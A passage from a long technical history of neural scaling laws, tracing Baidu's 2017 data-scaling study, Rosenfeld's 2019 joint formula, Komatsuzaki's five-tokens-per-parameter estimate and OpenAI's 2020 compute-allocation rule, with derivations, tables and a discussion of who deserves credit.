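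Ng left Baidu in March 2017, nine months before the paper came out. He was the Silicon Valley laboratory's best-known advocate and had argued for scale for years, so his absence could have reduced the paper's publicity and the funding for a follow-up. In the 2019 follow-up, two of the three authors, Hestness and Diamos, listed personal e-mail addresses below their Baidu affiliation, which may mean they too were leaving or had left.

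The evidence for this explanation is thin. The research continued for more than a year after Ng's departure, leading to a second paper, a conference talk and a third paper. But it did not lead to a language model anywhere near the 23.8 billion parameters that the authors had projected. Ng might not have built one had he stayed, since his laboratory's main successes were in speech.

Baidu had a sound business reason to stay with speech. In a 2018 talk, Hestness described a laboratory that wanted more data and computing power for its speech systems, and Baidu already offered voice search. By the paper's measurements, ten times the data would halve the errors in speech recognition. A company that trusted the scaling curves and regarded language models as components would have invested next in transcribed speech.

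The most important difference between the Baidu paper and OpenAI's is probably that Baidu's lacked a demonstration. Preprint status and small exponents explain the difference in attention less well, since OpenAI's paper shared both. But this is an inference from the order of events. The framing of language models as a spell check is the only explanation that the paper and its reviews document directly. It also helps explain the lack of a demonstration, because researchers who saw language models that way had no reason to ask for a very large one.

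### The argument over credit

The paper's reputation revived in late 2024, when people were asking whether scaling had stopped working. TIME opened a story on that question by crediting Baidu researchers with demonstrating in 2017 that more data and computing power brought mathematically predictable improvements. The story said that OpenAI had noticed the same trend and coined the term "scaling laws" in 2020.

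That account gets two details wrong. OpenAI popularised the term "scaling laws" but did not coin it, since Müller and colleagues had already used it for neural networks in the mid-1990s. Baidu measured error against the amount of data, not computing power.

Ng wrote at the end of 2024 that his team at Baidu had shown performance improving along a straight line on logarithmic axes as a model grows, and called this a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws. "Precursor" is a fair term, but his description overstates the similarity, because the main curves in the 2017 paper plot performance against the amount of data, not the size of the model. Ng was also praising a team he had hired, for a paper that came out after he had left.

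Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a garbled repost of a news article, describes an online debate over whether Chinese researchers had laid the groundwork for large models before American researchers did. Its main evidence is a November 2024 podcast in which Dario Amodei, a co-author of OpenAI's 2020 paper, recalled noticing at Baidu in late 2014 that speech models improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

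That recollection supports Baidu's claim to an early observation but only weakly supports a national claim. Baidu is a Chinese company, but the laboratory was in Sunnyvale, California, and Amodei and Ng both went on to work elsewhere in the United States. The answer also depends on what counts as the discovery. Baidu's study was the first to measure these curves for neural networks across so many kinds of task. But Cortes and colleagues had already fitted a power law to error and data at AT&T in 1993, and Baidu's paper lacked the rule for dividing a compute budget that made OpenAI's paper useful to anyone planning a large model.

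Diamos makes the strongest claim for Baidu's influence. He says that Amodei grasped the implications better than anyone else in the group and "took that and went on to put it into GPT-2". If he is right, the work mattered a great deal to the history of language models, though few people cited it. But Diamos was describing someone else's reasons from memory. Amodei co-wrote the 2015 speech study, where the pattern first appeared, but is not one of the 2017 paper's nine authors.

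## The 2019 formula joining model size and data

In September 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld, a doctoral student at MIT, released a paper with Amir Rosenfeld, Yonatan Belinkov and Nir Shavit that gave a formula combining model size and dataset size. The formula could make a forecast for a particular network trained on a particular dataset, which Baidu's two curves could not. They presented the paper in 2020 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Jonathan Rosenfeld restated and extended the result in his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*.

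### From two curves to one formula

The group started from what happens when only one quantity grows. If the dataset stays fixed while the network grows, error falls along a power law and then levels off, because the network has learned about all it can from that data. If the network stays fixed while the data grows, error levels off again, this time because the network is too small. With N for parameters and D for training examples (images or words), that gives two relations:

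- fixed data: error ≈ b × N^(−β) + a floor that depends on D
- fixed network: error ≈ a × D^(−α) + a floor that depends on N

The floor for a fixed dataset is the error that an unlimited network would reach on it. Size no longer matters there, so this error must fall as a power of D, as in the second relation. By the same argument, the floor for a fixed network must fall as a power of N. Both relations hold at once if

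error = a × D^(−α) + b × N^(−β) + c,

where c is the irreducible error. (The paper writes n for data and m for model size.)

Suppose the data term is 0.10, the size term is 0.02, c is 0.05, and both exponents are 0.5. The total error is 0.17. Quadrupling the data halves the data term and lowers the total to 0.12, while quadrupling the network's size lowers it only to 0.16. Either change quadruples the compute needed for a pass through the data, so in this case adding data is the better use of compute.

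The sum fails for very small networks and datasets, where its terms grow without limit. A classifier that guesses among ten equally common categories is wrong only 90% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore put the whole sum, x, through a second function, which simplifies to

error = g × x / √(x² + η²).

Here g is the error from guessing, and η is a fitted constant that sets the point at which the model starts to do better than guessing. When x is much larger than η, the error stays close to g. When x is much smaller, the error is nearly proportional to x and so follows the power laws. The group chose this function for convenience and did not claim that either part of the formula was the true law.

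For images, the number of categories determines the guessing limit g. For language, the researchers had to fit it, and on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 270,000 words the fit gave a loss of 6.60. Giving every word the same probability would produce a loss of about 12.5, so 6.60 is probably the loss of a model that has learned how common each word is and little else. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) later included a guessing limit in a much longer formula that also covers training steps and settings such as the learning rate.

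### The test on nine datasets

Rosenfeld and colleagues used six image collections and three text collections. The largest of each were ImageNet, with 1.2 million images, and WikiText-103, with about 100 million words from Wikipedia. They repeatedly halved each dataset, down to 1/32 or 1/64 of its full size, and varied the number of parameters by factors of four, so that the largest model had at least 4,096 times as many as the smallest. This gave 42 to 49 combinations of model size and dataset size for each collection. They used ResNets for images, LSTMs for the two smaller text collections and a Transformer for WikiText-103.

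Baidu had searched for the best network at each amount of data. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead widened every layer by a fixed rule and left the learning rate, batch size and other settings alone. Each forecast from their formula therefore came with a full description of the network that should achieve it. But settings chosen for one size may suit another badly, so some networks may have done worse than they could have. The group acknowledged testing only constant settings.

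They fitted the formula's five or six constants to 90% of the combinations, checked it on the rest, and repeated this until they had checked every combination. The mean deviation was below 1% for every dataset, with a standard deviation below 5%. The standard deviation is more informative, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the mean.

In a harder test, the researchers used small runs to forecast large ones. For ImageNet, they fitted the formula to networks with at most 1/16 of the full 25.5 million parameters, trained on at most 1/8 of the images. Its forecasts for the larger runs were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. For an error rate of 25%, a deviation of 4.5% is about one percentage point. The same test on WikiText-103 gave an average deviation of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 1.7%. The largest run in each fit used about 1/128 of the compute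 of the largest run it forecast.

Forecasts were poor when the small runs had barely improved on guessing, because such runs contain almost no information about the slopes. This happened with the texture, aircraft and human action datasets. On the human action dataset, the largest networks also began to overfit, and their error rose slightly. The formula can't reproduce this, because adding parameters never raises the error it gives.

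The formula also fitted three image network designs, two of them trained with both SGD and Adam. It also fitted networks that grew in depth instead of width. Rosenfeld concluded that error depends on width and depth separately rather than on the parameter count itself. A curve fitted in N therefore applies to only one way of enlarging a network.

The study's main weakness was its small scale. Its largest language model had 41 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, when OpenAI's GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion. Rosenfeld later described OpenAI's 2020 paper as reporting "very similar results" for language at a much larger scale.

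### A rule for spending compute, left in the algebra

The discussion section of the 2019 paper contains the beginnings of a compute-optimal rule. If every run makes the same number of passes through its data, compute is proportional to N × D. Rosenfeld and colleagues looked for the smallest product that gives a chosen error, and found that it satisfies

α × a × D^(−α) = β × b × N^(−β).

At that point, 1% more data and a 1% larger network would reduce the error equally. The best model size therefore grows as C^(α/(α+β)). The paper did not substitute numbers into this rule, but it reported its fitted exponents, which imply the growth rates below.

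| Dataset | α (data) | β (size) | Model growth for ten times the compute | Data growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.61 | 3.6 times | 2.8 times |
| WikiText-103 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 3.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Penn Treebank | 0.81 | 0.34 | 5.1 times | 2.0 times |
| WikiText-2 | 1.01 | 0.22 | 6.6 times | 1.5 times |

(The exponents are much steeper than Baidu's mainly because they describe only the part of the error that can shrink.)

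The figures for WikiText-103 are close to the equal growth that DeepMind recommended in 2022. But the figures for the two smaller text collections, with 0.9 million and 2 million words, favour larger models much more strongly, so these fits could not have settled how to balance model size and data. The networks also trained on the same text many times, whereas large language models mostly train on new text. Later researchers remember the formula as a way to predict performance. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, lists this as the formula's purpose, rather than finding the best ratio of data to model size.

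### Whether size and data simply add

If the terms add, doubling the model's size removes the same amount of error however much data there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 language models with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and found that a larger model helps more when there is more data. The plain sum, which DeepMind also used in 2022, was accurate in the middle of their range but off by several percent where size and data were badly out of balance.

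Raising the sum of the two shrinking terms to a fitted power removed most of that error. In forecasts for larger models, the average deviation fell from 1.48% to 0.47%. For runs well beyond the fitted range in both size and data, it fell only slightly on this collection, from 2.46% to 2.31%, but fell from 5.17% to 0.70% on a second collection that Videau and colleagues trained themselves.

Unlike a plain sum, the full 2019 formula includes a guessing function that flattens as x grows, so it predicts that a shortage of data reduces the benefit of a larger network. Videau and colleagues measured an effect in the same direction. They did not include the full formula in their comparison, so it remains unclear whether the formula predicts the right size of effect.

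Researchers also disagree about which formula came first. Caballero and colleagues credit Rosenfeld's group with the first formula in several variables, to the best of their knowledge, while *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) credits OpenAI's formula of January 2020. Rosenfeld's formula dates from 2019, and Epoch AI's *scaling laws literature review* also places the joint formula before the field expanded in 2020 and 2021. A formula that Müller and colleagues tested in the 1990s already contained both model size and data, but in it, adding parameters increased the error. Rosenfeld's seems to be the first in which increasing either quantity reduces the error.

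### Working backwards from a target

Baidu's researchers had meanwhile used their separate curves for data and model size to estimate what reaching a given accuracy would require. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness and colleagues took target accuracies from experts and earlier studies, used the learning curve to calculate how much data each target required, and then used the other curve to find the model size. They made projections for the word model and four other tasks. The last column assumes a single processor comparable to the best then available, but with unlimited memory.

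| Task | Best result then | Target | Data growth | Model growth | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 19.4% wrong | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 84 days |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% wrong characters | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 93 days |
| Translation | 28% wrong word pieces | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | about 44 years |
| Character language model | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971 times | 456 times | about 9,600 years |

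They judged the image and speech targets achievable, since about 100 processors would cut a pass to less than a day. They thought language would need significant innovation beyond the existing ways of dividing the work among processors.

These projections, like the one for words, ignore any error floor. Rosenfeld's formula includes one, and its fitted constants for ImageNet imply an error of about 19% even with unlimited data and a network of unlimited size, which would put the 5% target out of reach. Image classifiers have since gone well below 19%, using other designs and far more data. The fitted floor was a limit for one family of networks trained in one way, rather than a property of the images.

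### Five tokens per parameter

Neither group had compared ways of using a fixed amount of compute to train a language model. Komatsuzaki did so on a single GPU in *One Epoch Is All You Need* (June 2019). He objected that compute had grown along with the data in Baidu's study, so its results offered better models only to those who could pay for more training.

An epoch is one pass through a dataset. Language models at the time were often trained for dozens of epochs, and Komatsuzaki argued this was wasteful because new text is cheap compared with training. In one test, training a Transformer with 45 million parameters for ten epochs on 45 million words took 65,000 updates. With new text throughout, the same network reached an equally low loss after about 20,000.

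To choose the model's size, Komatsuzaki trained Transformers with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters on the public dataset of about a billion words that Baidu had used, and compared their losses at equal compute. The smallest model was best until it had been trained on 11.5 tokens per parameter. The middle one was best between 1.8 and 12.9 tokens per parameter, and the largest was best above 1.5. These ranges overlap between 1.8 and 11.5. The geometric mean of those two limits is about 4.6, which Komatsuzaki rounded to 5.

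That is weak evidence for a rule, because the width of the overlap depends partly on how far apart the three sizes were. The crossing points are somewhat better evidence. Where the small and middle models tied, the small one had been trained on 11.5 tokens per parameter and the middle one on 1.8, with a geometric mean of 4.6. Where the middle and large models tied, at seven times the compute, the figures were 12.9 and 1.5, with a mean of 4.4. A nearly constant ratio means that the best model size and the amount of text grow in equal proportion, as DeepMind concluded in 2022, but the evidence here is only two crossings between small models.

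Komatsuzaki then applied the ratio to existing systems. He estimated that Google's BERT had processed 340 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and that GPT-2 had processed 106 or 530, depending on how many passes OpenAI had made over the data. By this ratio, both models were much too small for the amount of training they received. Komatsuzaki thought that training larger models more briefly on new text might cut the cost of reaching the same performance by up to a factor of ten.

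## OpenAI's 2020 laws for language models

Komatsuzaki had compared three sizes of model on a single GPU. Seven months later, in January 2020, OpenAI published a much larger study of the same trade-off. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, and Dario Amodei, who had worked on Baidu's speech system, advised them throughout. The team measured how a language model's loss depends on its size, training data and training compute, then derived a rule for allocating a compute budget.

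### The experiments

The researchers trained Transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. The training text came from web pages whose links on Reddit had a score of at least three. The full dataset held about 23 billion tokens, and the researchers cut it to as few as 22 million for experiments on dataset size.

Most runs used the same schedule of 250,000 updates with 524,288 tokens each, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the dataset. The researchers recorded the loss throughout, so they could also use each run to estimate what the model would achieve with less compute.

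"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" left the embedding tables for tokens and their positions out of the parameter count because, with them included, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size. Without them, models of different depths fell on one line, apart from single-layer networks and a few with extreme proportions. The omission is large for small models. By the paper's formula, a network with one layer and a width of 8 has 768 parameters, but its table for 50,257 tokens would hold about 402,000 more.

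At a fixed parameter count, the network's shape had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's shape, which has 48 narrower layers. But on OpenAI's own curve for model size, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. That difference matters to someone paying for one model, though it is hardly visible on a graph where model size spans a factor of two million.

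Two further checks suggested that the curves were not specific to the setup. When the researchers tested the models on books and Wikipedia, the loss stayed a roughly constant amount above the loss on the Reddit-linked pages as both fell. LSTMs trained on the same text did as well as Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but worse on later ones, where the models had more earlier text to use.

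### Three power laws

The paper gives a separate law for each quantity. Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. The last two columns follow from the exponents.

| Limiting quantity | Law | Loss left after ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 84% | about 9,100 times |
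| Training tokens | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 80% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 89% | about 1 million times |

Each law assumes that nothing else limits the model. The parameter law describes models trained nearly to convergence (the point where further training stops helping) on plentiful text. OpenAI trained one model design with about 700 million parameters on different amounts of text to find the data law, and stopped each run when its test loss stopped falling. The compute law assumes the best model size for each amount of compute. The data law covers the narrowest range, and OpenAI's fits that included dataset size were poor at 22 million tokens, where one pass through the text took only about 40 updates.

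Kaplan and colleagues also joined model size and data in one formula:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D.

N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data. With unlimited data the formula reduces to the law for parameters, and with an unlimited model it reduces to the law for data. The researchers chose this form partly because they expected overfitting to shrink as 1/D when data is plentiful, though they admitted that this argument was speculative. Videau and colleagues fitted an outer power with the same role in 2026, but they made the exponents for size and data inside the brackets independent, whereas OpenAI had tied them together.

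According to this formula, the penalty for having too little data depends on N^0.74/D, so a model eight times as large needs about five times the data to avoid overfitting. Models with fewer than a billion parameters could train on the whole collection with little overfitting. The formula describes models trained until they stop improving, which takes more compute than necessary to reach a given loss. OpenAI based its rule for allocating compute on a different formula, which covers models whose training stops earlier.

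### Deriving the spending rule

The second formula gives the loss of a model with N parameters after S updates, when text is plentiful:

L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76.

The first term is the loss the model would reach if it trained forever, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. With the fitted constants (N_c is 6.5 × 10^13 and S_c is 2,100), the first term is about 2.35 for a model with a billion parameters. The second term adds 0.31 after 10,000 updates and only 0.05 after 100,000.

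Compute also depends on the batch size, B, measured here in tokens. A bigger batch gives a more reliable update, so training needs fewer updates, but past a point called the critical batch size, the extra tokens are mostly redundant. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), by McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, found that the critical batch size ranged from 20 examples for one simple task to over 10 million for another task. Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of tokens, a reasonable compromise between training time and compute.

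For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size depended on the loss, L, and not directly on the model's size. It was proportional to L^(−1/0.21), so it doubled with each 13% fall in loss. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues also found that model size matters little, and that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of data.

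The rule then follows in five steps:

1. Training compute is C = 6 × N × B × S, since B × S is the number of tokens processed. With C fixed, a larger model leaves room for fewer updates: S = C/(6NB).
2. Put this into the formula for loss. Enlarging the model now shrinks the first term but raises the second.
3. The loss is lowest where a small change in N alters the two terms by equal and opposite amounts. This happens when 0.077 × (N_c/N)^0.077 = 0.76 × (S_c/S)^0.76. The second term is then about a tenth of the first, whatever the budget.
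4. Because the two terms keep the same ratio, each is proportional to the total loss. So N grows as L^(−1/0.077), or L^−13.0, and S grows as L^(−1/0.76), or L^−1.3. The batch size grows as L^−4.8.
5. Multiply the three together. Compute grows as L^−19.1, so the loss falls as C^−0.052, and the best model size grows as C^(13.0/19.1), or C^0.68.

Kaplan and colleagues also found the best sizes directly, by checking which of their models had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave the exponents they recommended:

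N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

They considered the two methods to be in good agreement, and their main text gives the derived exponent as 0.71. The published constants give 0.68, as above. The difference is minor for a tenfold increase in compute, where the best model grows 4.8 times with one exponent and 5.4 times with the other. Over a millionfold increase it becomes a factor of two. (The measured 0.73 has its own problem, since *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) later showed that very small models and uncounted embeddings are enough to produce an exponent close to it.)

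### What ten times the compute buys

Under OpenAI's 2020 laws, a tenfold increase in compute should go into a model about 5.4 times as large (10^0.73), trained on about 1.9 times as much text (10^0.27). Nearly all of the extra text goes into the batches, which become 1.7 times as large, while the number of updates grows by only 7%. This was convenient for a laboratory with many processors, because updates have to happen one after another, but different processors can work on parts of the same batch at once.

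With the paper's constants, the rule gives specific plans. The table's first column lists the minimum compute, which assumes very small batches. Training at the critical batch size takes twice as much compute.

| Minimum compute (petaflop/s-days) | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 |
| 10 | 7 billion | 37 billion | 5.3 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.9 |
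| 1,000 | 201 billion | 129 billion | 0.6 |

OpenAI's advice on the ratio of training tokens to parameters, shown in the last column, was unusual. Komatsuzaki had suggested about five tokens per parameter at any scale. Under OpenAI's rule, the ratio falls by almost two thirds with every tenfold increase in compute, so at large enough budgets a model has more parameters than training tokens. The two rules agree at a budget of about 10 petaflop/s-days.

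By OpenAI's formula, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A slightly wrong size therefore matters little for a single training run, but the best size is hard to locate because many sizes give almost the same result. A small error in the exponent matters much more when someone extends the rule to a budget hundreds of times larger.

### Stopping early

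The balance in step 3 also determines when to stop training. Since the second term should be a tenth of the first, a developer uses the least compute to reach a given loss by stopping when the loss is still about 10% above the level where that model would converge. The model would keep improving with more training, but that compute would lower the loss further if the developer used it to train a larger model from the start.

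Kaplan and colleagues compared their method with the common practice of training until the loss is within about 2% of its converged value. To reach the same loss, their method uses a model 2.7 times as large, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less total compute.

A larger model also uses more compute each time someone runs it, and the compute allocation rule counts only training. Kaplan and colleagues noted that a smaller model makes sense when the compute needed to run it matters. Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) proposed compressing large models after training, in *Train Large, Then Compress*. They worked at Berkeley at the same time as the OpenAI group and reached the same advice by measuring training time on translation models and on models that fill in missing words. Larger models took longer over each update but needed so many fewer updates that they usually reached a given error sooner.

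After training, Li and colleagues compressed the models by storing each parameter less precisely and setting the smallest ones to zero. Large models lost less accuracy from this than small ones. For most memory limits, a heavily compressed large model did better than a lightly compressed small one. The advice stopped working for the very largest models, which no longer trained faster and overfitted when given only 1% of the text. Li and colleagues didn't fit an exponent, so their experiments support the direction of OpenAI's rule but not the figure of 0.73.

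### What was new

OpenAI's paper was the first to give both a measured curve of loss against training compute and a numerical rule for dividing the compute. Kaplan and colleagues cited earlier work that had addressed parts of the problem. Rosenfeld's group had left the algebra for such a rule unfinished, and Komatsuzaki had given a rough ratio. Hestness and colleagues had projected the compute needed to reach target accuracies, which did not help a laboratory with a fixed budget choose a model size.

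The range of model sizes and compute was also new. OpenAI's largest model had two million times as many parameters as its smallest, and over 35 times as many as the largest language model in Rosenfeld's study. Its compute law covered about eight orders of magnitude. Its dataset sizes varied by a factor of a thousand, which was no wider than Baidu's widest range.

The two companies' results also differed on whether text or parameters should grow faster. By Baidu's curves, a word model with ten times the parameters went with about 28 times the text. OpenAI's overfitting formula gives 5.5 times the text for the same increase in parameters, and its rule for allocating compute gives only 2.3 times. These figures don't directly contradict each other, because Baidu's don't account for the compute used in training. But someone deciding what to invest in would have drawn quite different lessons from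 them. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reported that the same pattern held outside language. OpenAI trained Transformers to predict small images pixel by pixel, compressed video, images paired with captions, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems. In each domain the loss fell as a power law towards a constant floor, but the exponents varied a good deal. With increasing compute C, the part of the loss above the floor fell as C^−0.19 for 8-by-8-pixel images and C^−0.10 for 32-by-32-pixel ones.

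The best model size varied much less, growing as roughly C^0.7 in every domain, with exponents from 0.64 to 0.75. Henighan and colleagues had not expected the exponents to be so similar, and they concluded that the lesson from language applied generally. The agreement is weaker support for the rule than it looks, because they used much the same procedure as in January, and a flaw in it could have affected every domain. They again left embeddings out of the parameter count and read the best sizes from the curves of unfinished runs. They also skipped the correction for batch size, which they expected to matter little for large models.

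Other findings carried over less well. The best networks for images and mathematics were much deeper and narrower than those for language. Larger mathematics models did better on problems harder than any in training, but only because they had learned the training problems better. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

Henighan and colleagues interpreted a floor as the unpredictability of the data itself and the loss above it as what the model had yet to learn. By that measure, models with a billion parameters were nearly perfect at predicting the 8 by 8 images. The researchers could not estimate a floor for language, even using OpenAI's largest models.

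When the researchers retrained their image models to recognise objects, the error kept falling with model size along a straight line on logarithmic axes, well past the point where the original loss had begun to level off near its floor. Even very small improvements in loss could apparently carry useful information about what was in a picture.

### Two laws that could not both continue

Kaplan and colleagues reported a contradiction in their own results. Their data law gives the lowest loss that any model can reach with a given amount of text, D. Under their rule for allocating compute, D grows only as C^0.27, where C is the amount of compute. Since the limit falls as D^−0.095, it falls as about C^−0.026. The compute law predicts that loss falls as C^−0.050, nearly twice as steeply on logarithmic axes, so the two lines must cross. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than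 the data law allows.

The paper's constants show where this happens:

| Minimum compute (petaflop/s-days) | Training tokens under the rule | Loss predicted by the compute law | Lowest loss the data law allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

At a million petaflop/s-days, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for the amount of text used. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two laws' predictions cross at roughly 10^4 petaflop/s-days, with about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7. They warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, because small changes in the exponents move the crossing a long way. For comparison, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on their standard schedule took about 14 petaflop/s-days.

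The overfitting formula led to a similar conflict. It requires data to grow as C^0.54 when model size grows as C^0.73, but under the spending rule the exponent for data is only half as large. Taken literally, the two together would mean that a large enough model overfits even if it never sees the same text twice.

At least one of the trends therefore had to fail at or before the crossing. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text at that point. The loss there, 1.7 per token, would then be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss of language. They offered little evidence for this, and the two fitted lines may cross only because one of the fits is wrong.

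Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict in their image models and suggested a less dramatic explanation. Larger models learn more from each example the first time they see it. Small models miss much of what the text could teach them, and enlarging them is an efficient way to recover it. Eventually models learn nearly everything they can from a single pass, and only new data can lower the loss further. The compute curve would then bend to follow the data law, and the best way to divide compute between model size and data would change.

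A blog post, *the scaling inconsistency*, compared this to mining. A better extractor gets more out of a quarry, but once it removes nearly everything, the only way to get more is to find a bigger quarry. The post predicted that developers would soon have to spend more of their extra compute on data. It put this change only a little beyond the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model that year, and said the web probably didn't have enough good text to go much further.

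Under both explanations, the rule for allocating compute is right at the scales OpenAI had measured and fails later. The contradiction could also arise if the rule allocated too little compute to data from the start. If the best amount of data grew as C^0.5, the limit set by the data law would fall as C^−0.048, and its line would run nearly parallel to the compute law's.

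## Whether the 2019 and 2020 papers were independent discoveries

Rosenfeld's group posted its formula relating error to model size and data on 27 September 2019. OpenAI posted a different one on 23 January 2020, when Baidu's study had been public for about two years. The groups may have found the same regularity independently, or they may have learned of it from one another. This affects both who deserves credit and how strong the evidence is, because agreement between groups supports a law better if they didn't know of each other's work.

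A group's idea is independent if the group came to expect predictable improvement without learning of it from the other group. Its method is independent if the group designed its own experiments and analysis, and its result is independent if the group did not take its formulas or numbers from the other. A laboratory that reads about a power law and then measures it with new experiments has borrowed the idea but not the method.

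The answer also depends on what counts as the discovery. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats the early work as research on whether loss is predictable, and begins its account of scaling laws with OpenAI's paper. Weng used to work at OpenAI. On that view, predictable improvement and the rule for allocating compute are separate discoveries, and a group could have made the second after learning of the first from others.

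### Baidu and Rosenfeld's group

Rosenfeld and colleagues clearly knew the study by Hestness and colleagues, which they call the "most relevant to our work." They describe its power law between error and data as strikingly consistent across vision, language and speech. They then set out to add a way to predict the error of a particular network, which the earlier study lacked.

Rosenfeld and his colleagues had possible sources other than Baidu, including papers they cite from 2015, 2017 and 2018 that had found power laws between error and the amount of data. For the effect of model size, they drew on EfficientNet, a family of image networks that Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le of Google had introduced in 2019. Tan and Le had shown that enlarging a network in only one way, such as making it wider, brings gains that level off, and that increasing width, depth and image resolution together works better.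 Rosenfeld's formula connects this levelling off with the size of the dataset, which Tan and Le had not done.

The group also had its own reason for wanting a formula. Network designers often compare candidates at a small size and then use the winner at a large one, without knowing how well it will perform there. The group's four members listed affiliations with MIT, York University, Harvard, Tel Aviv University and the start-up Neural Magic, and none had co-written Baidu's paper, so any influence from Baidu probably came through its publications.

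The idea that error falls as a power of the data was not independent of Baidu's work, and Rosenfeld's group did not claim that it was. Their method was mostly independent, because they enlarged one design by a fixed rule, whereas Baidu had searched for the best network at every scale. The joint formula was the group's own result.

The 2019 paper's good fit to a power law is only modest support for Baidu's findings, because researchers who expect a power law are more likely to choose one when they fit their data. The paper's forecasts are better evidence. Rosenfeld's group fitted the formula to small runs and then predicted the results of much larger ones to within a few percent, which would have been unlikely if the curve had the wrong shape.

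### Rosenfeld's group and OpenAI

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI could have read the 2019 paper before publishing their own, and they cite it. In a footnote, they say it appeared "after this work was completed" and makes similar predictions for how loss depends on model size and data. In the main text, they describe it as "very recent work" that fits a formula similar to theirs.

The reference list contains Rosenfeld's paper twice. The footnote cites one entry and the main text cites the other, which suggests that someone added the two mentions at different times. One would expect late additions like this if a related paper turned up when the text was nearly finished.

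The footnote gives no completion date for the work, but other details narrow the period. OpenAI's training text includes pages linked on Reddit up to October 2018, so experiments on the full collection can't have begun earlier. The paper also cites T5, a language model that Google announced in late October 2019. OpenAI was therefore still revising the text almost four weeks after Rosenfeld's paper appeared, so "this work" probably refers to the research rather than the writing.

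OpenAI could have done the experiments in the roughly eleven months before September 2019. It may also have been able to do them in the 118 days between the two papers, since it already had the dataset and had trained a model of the largest size. A dated draft or talk would be stronger evidence than a statement from one of the parties.

The formulas provide a check that does not rely on anyone's word. Rosenfeld's adds a term for data, a term for size and a constant floor before applying its correction for guessing. OpenAI's has no floor, and it raises the sum of its two terms to a power. This changes what happens to the extra loss that a model suffers because its text is limited:

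| Change, when text is plentiful | Extra loss in OpenAI's formula | Extra loss in Rosenfeld's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the text | falls by half | falls by 40% |
| Twice the parameters | rises by about 60% | stays the same |

The 40% figure uses the exponent of 0.74 that Rosenfeld's group fitted to WikiText-103. The predictions are only broadly similar. Someone adapting the 2019 formula could have made these changes, but would have needed a reason to remove the floor and tie the two exponents together. Kaplan and colleagues built their formula from their separate laws for model size and dataset size, and an argument about how overfitting should shrink as the dataset grows.

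The 2019 paper had even less influence on OpenAI's rule for allocating compute. That rule depends on how loss falls with the number of updates, which is missing from both Rosenfeld's formula and the unfinished rule derived from it.

OpenAI's method and results were therefore probably independent of Rosenfeld's. A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that the two groups had read much of the same work. Both papers cite Baidu's study, Banko and Brill's billion-word experiment and EfficientNet. By 2019, anyone who had read about separate curves for data and model size had good reason to try combining them.

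### What OpenAI had from Baidu

Kaplan and colleagues describe Baidu's 2017 paper and its 2019 follow-up as "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". They therefore knew of both papers by the time they published, but the citation does not show whether they read them before planning the experiments or found them while writing up. Kaplan and colleagues also credit two papers from 2001, one by Banko and Brill and one by Joshua Goodman, with finding early power laws between performance and data.

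*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, OpenAI's 2020 paper, does not cite *Deep Speech 2*, the 2015 speech paper in which Amodei and his colleagues at Baidu had already described error falling as a power law in data. Amodei also co-wrote the OpenAI paper. The most direct link between the two laboratories is that some of the same people worked at both, which a search of the citations alone would miss.

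| Person | Work at Baidu | Later employer | Part in OpenAI's January 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2015 speech study | OpenAI, after a period at Google | Author; gave guidance throughout |
| Rewon Child | Speech research | OpenAI | Author; helped build the Transformer software |
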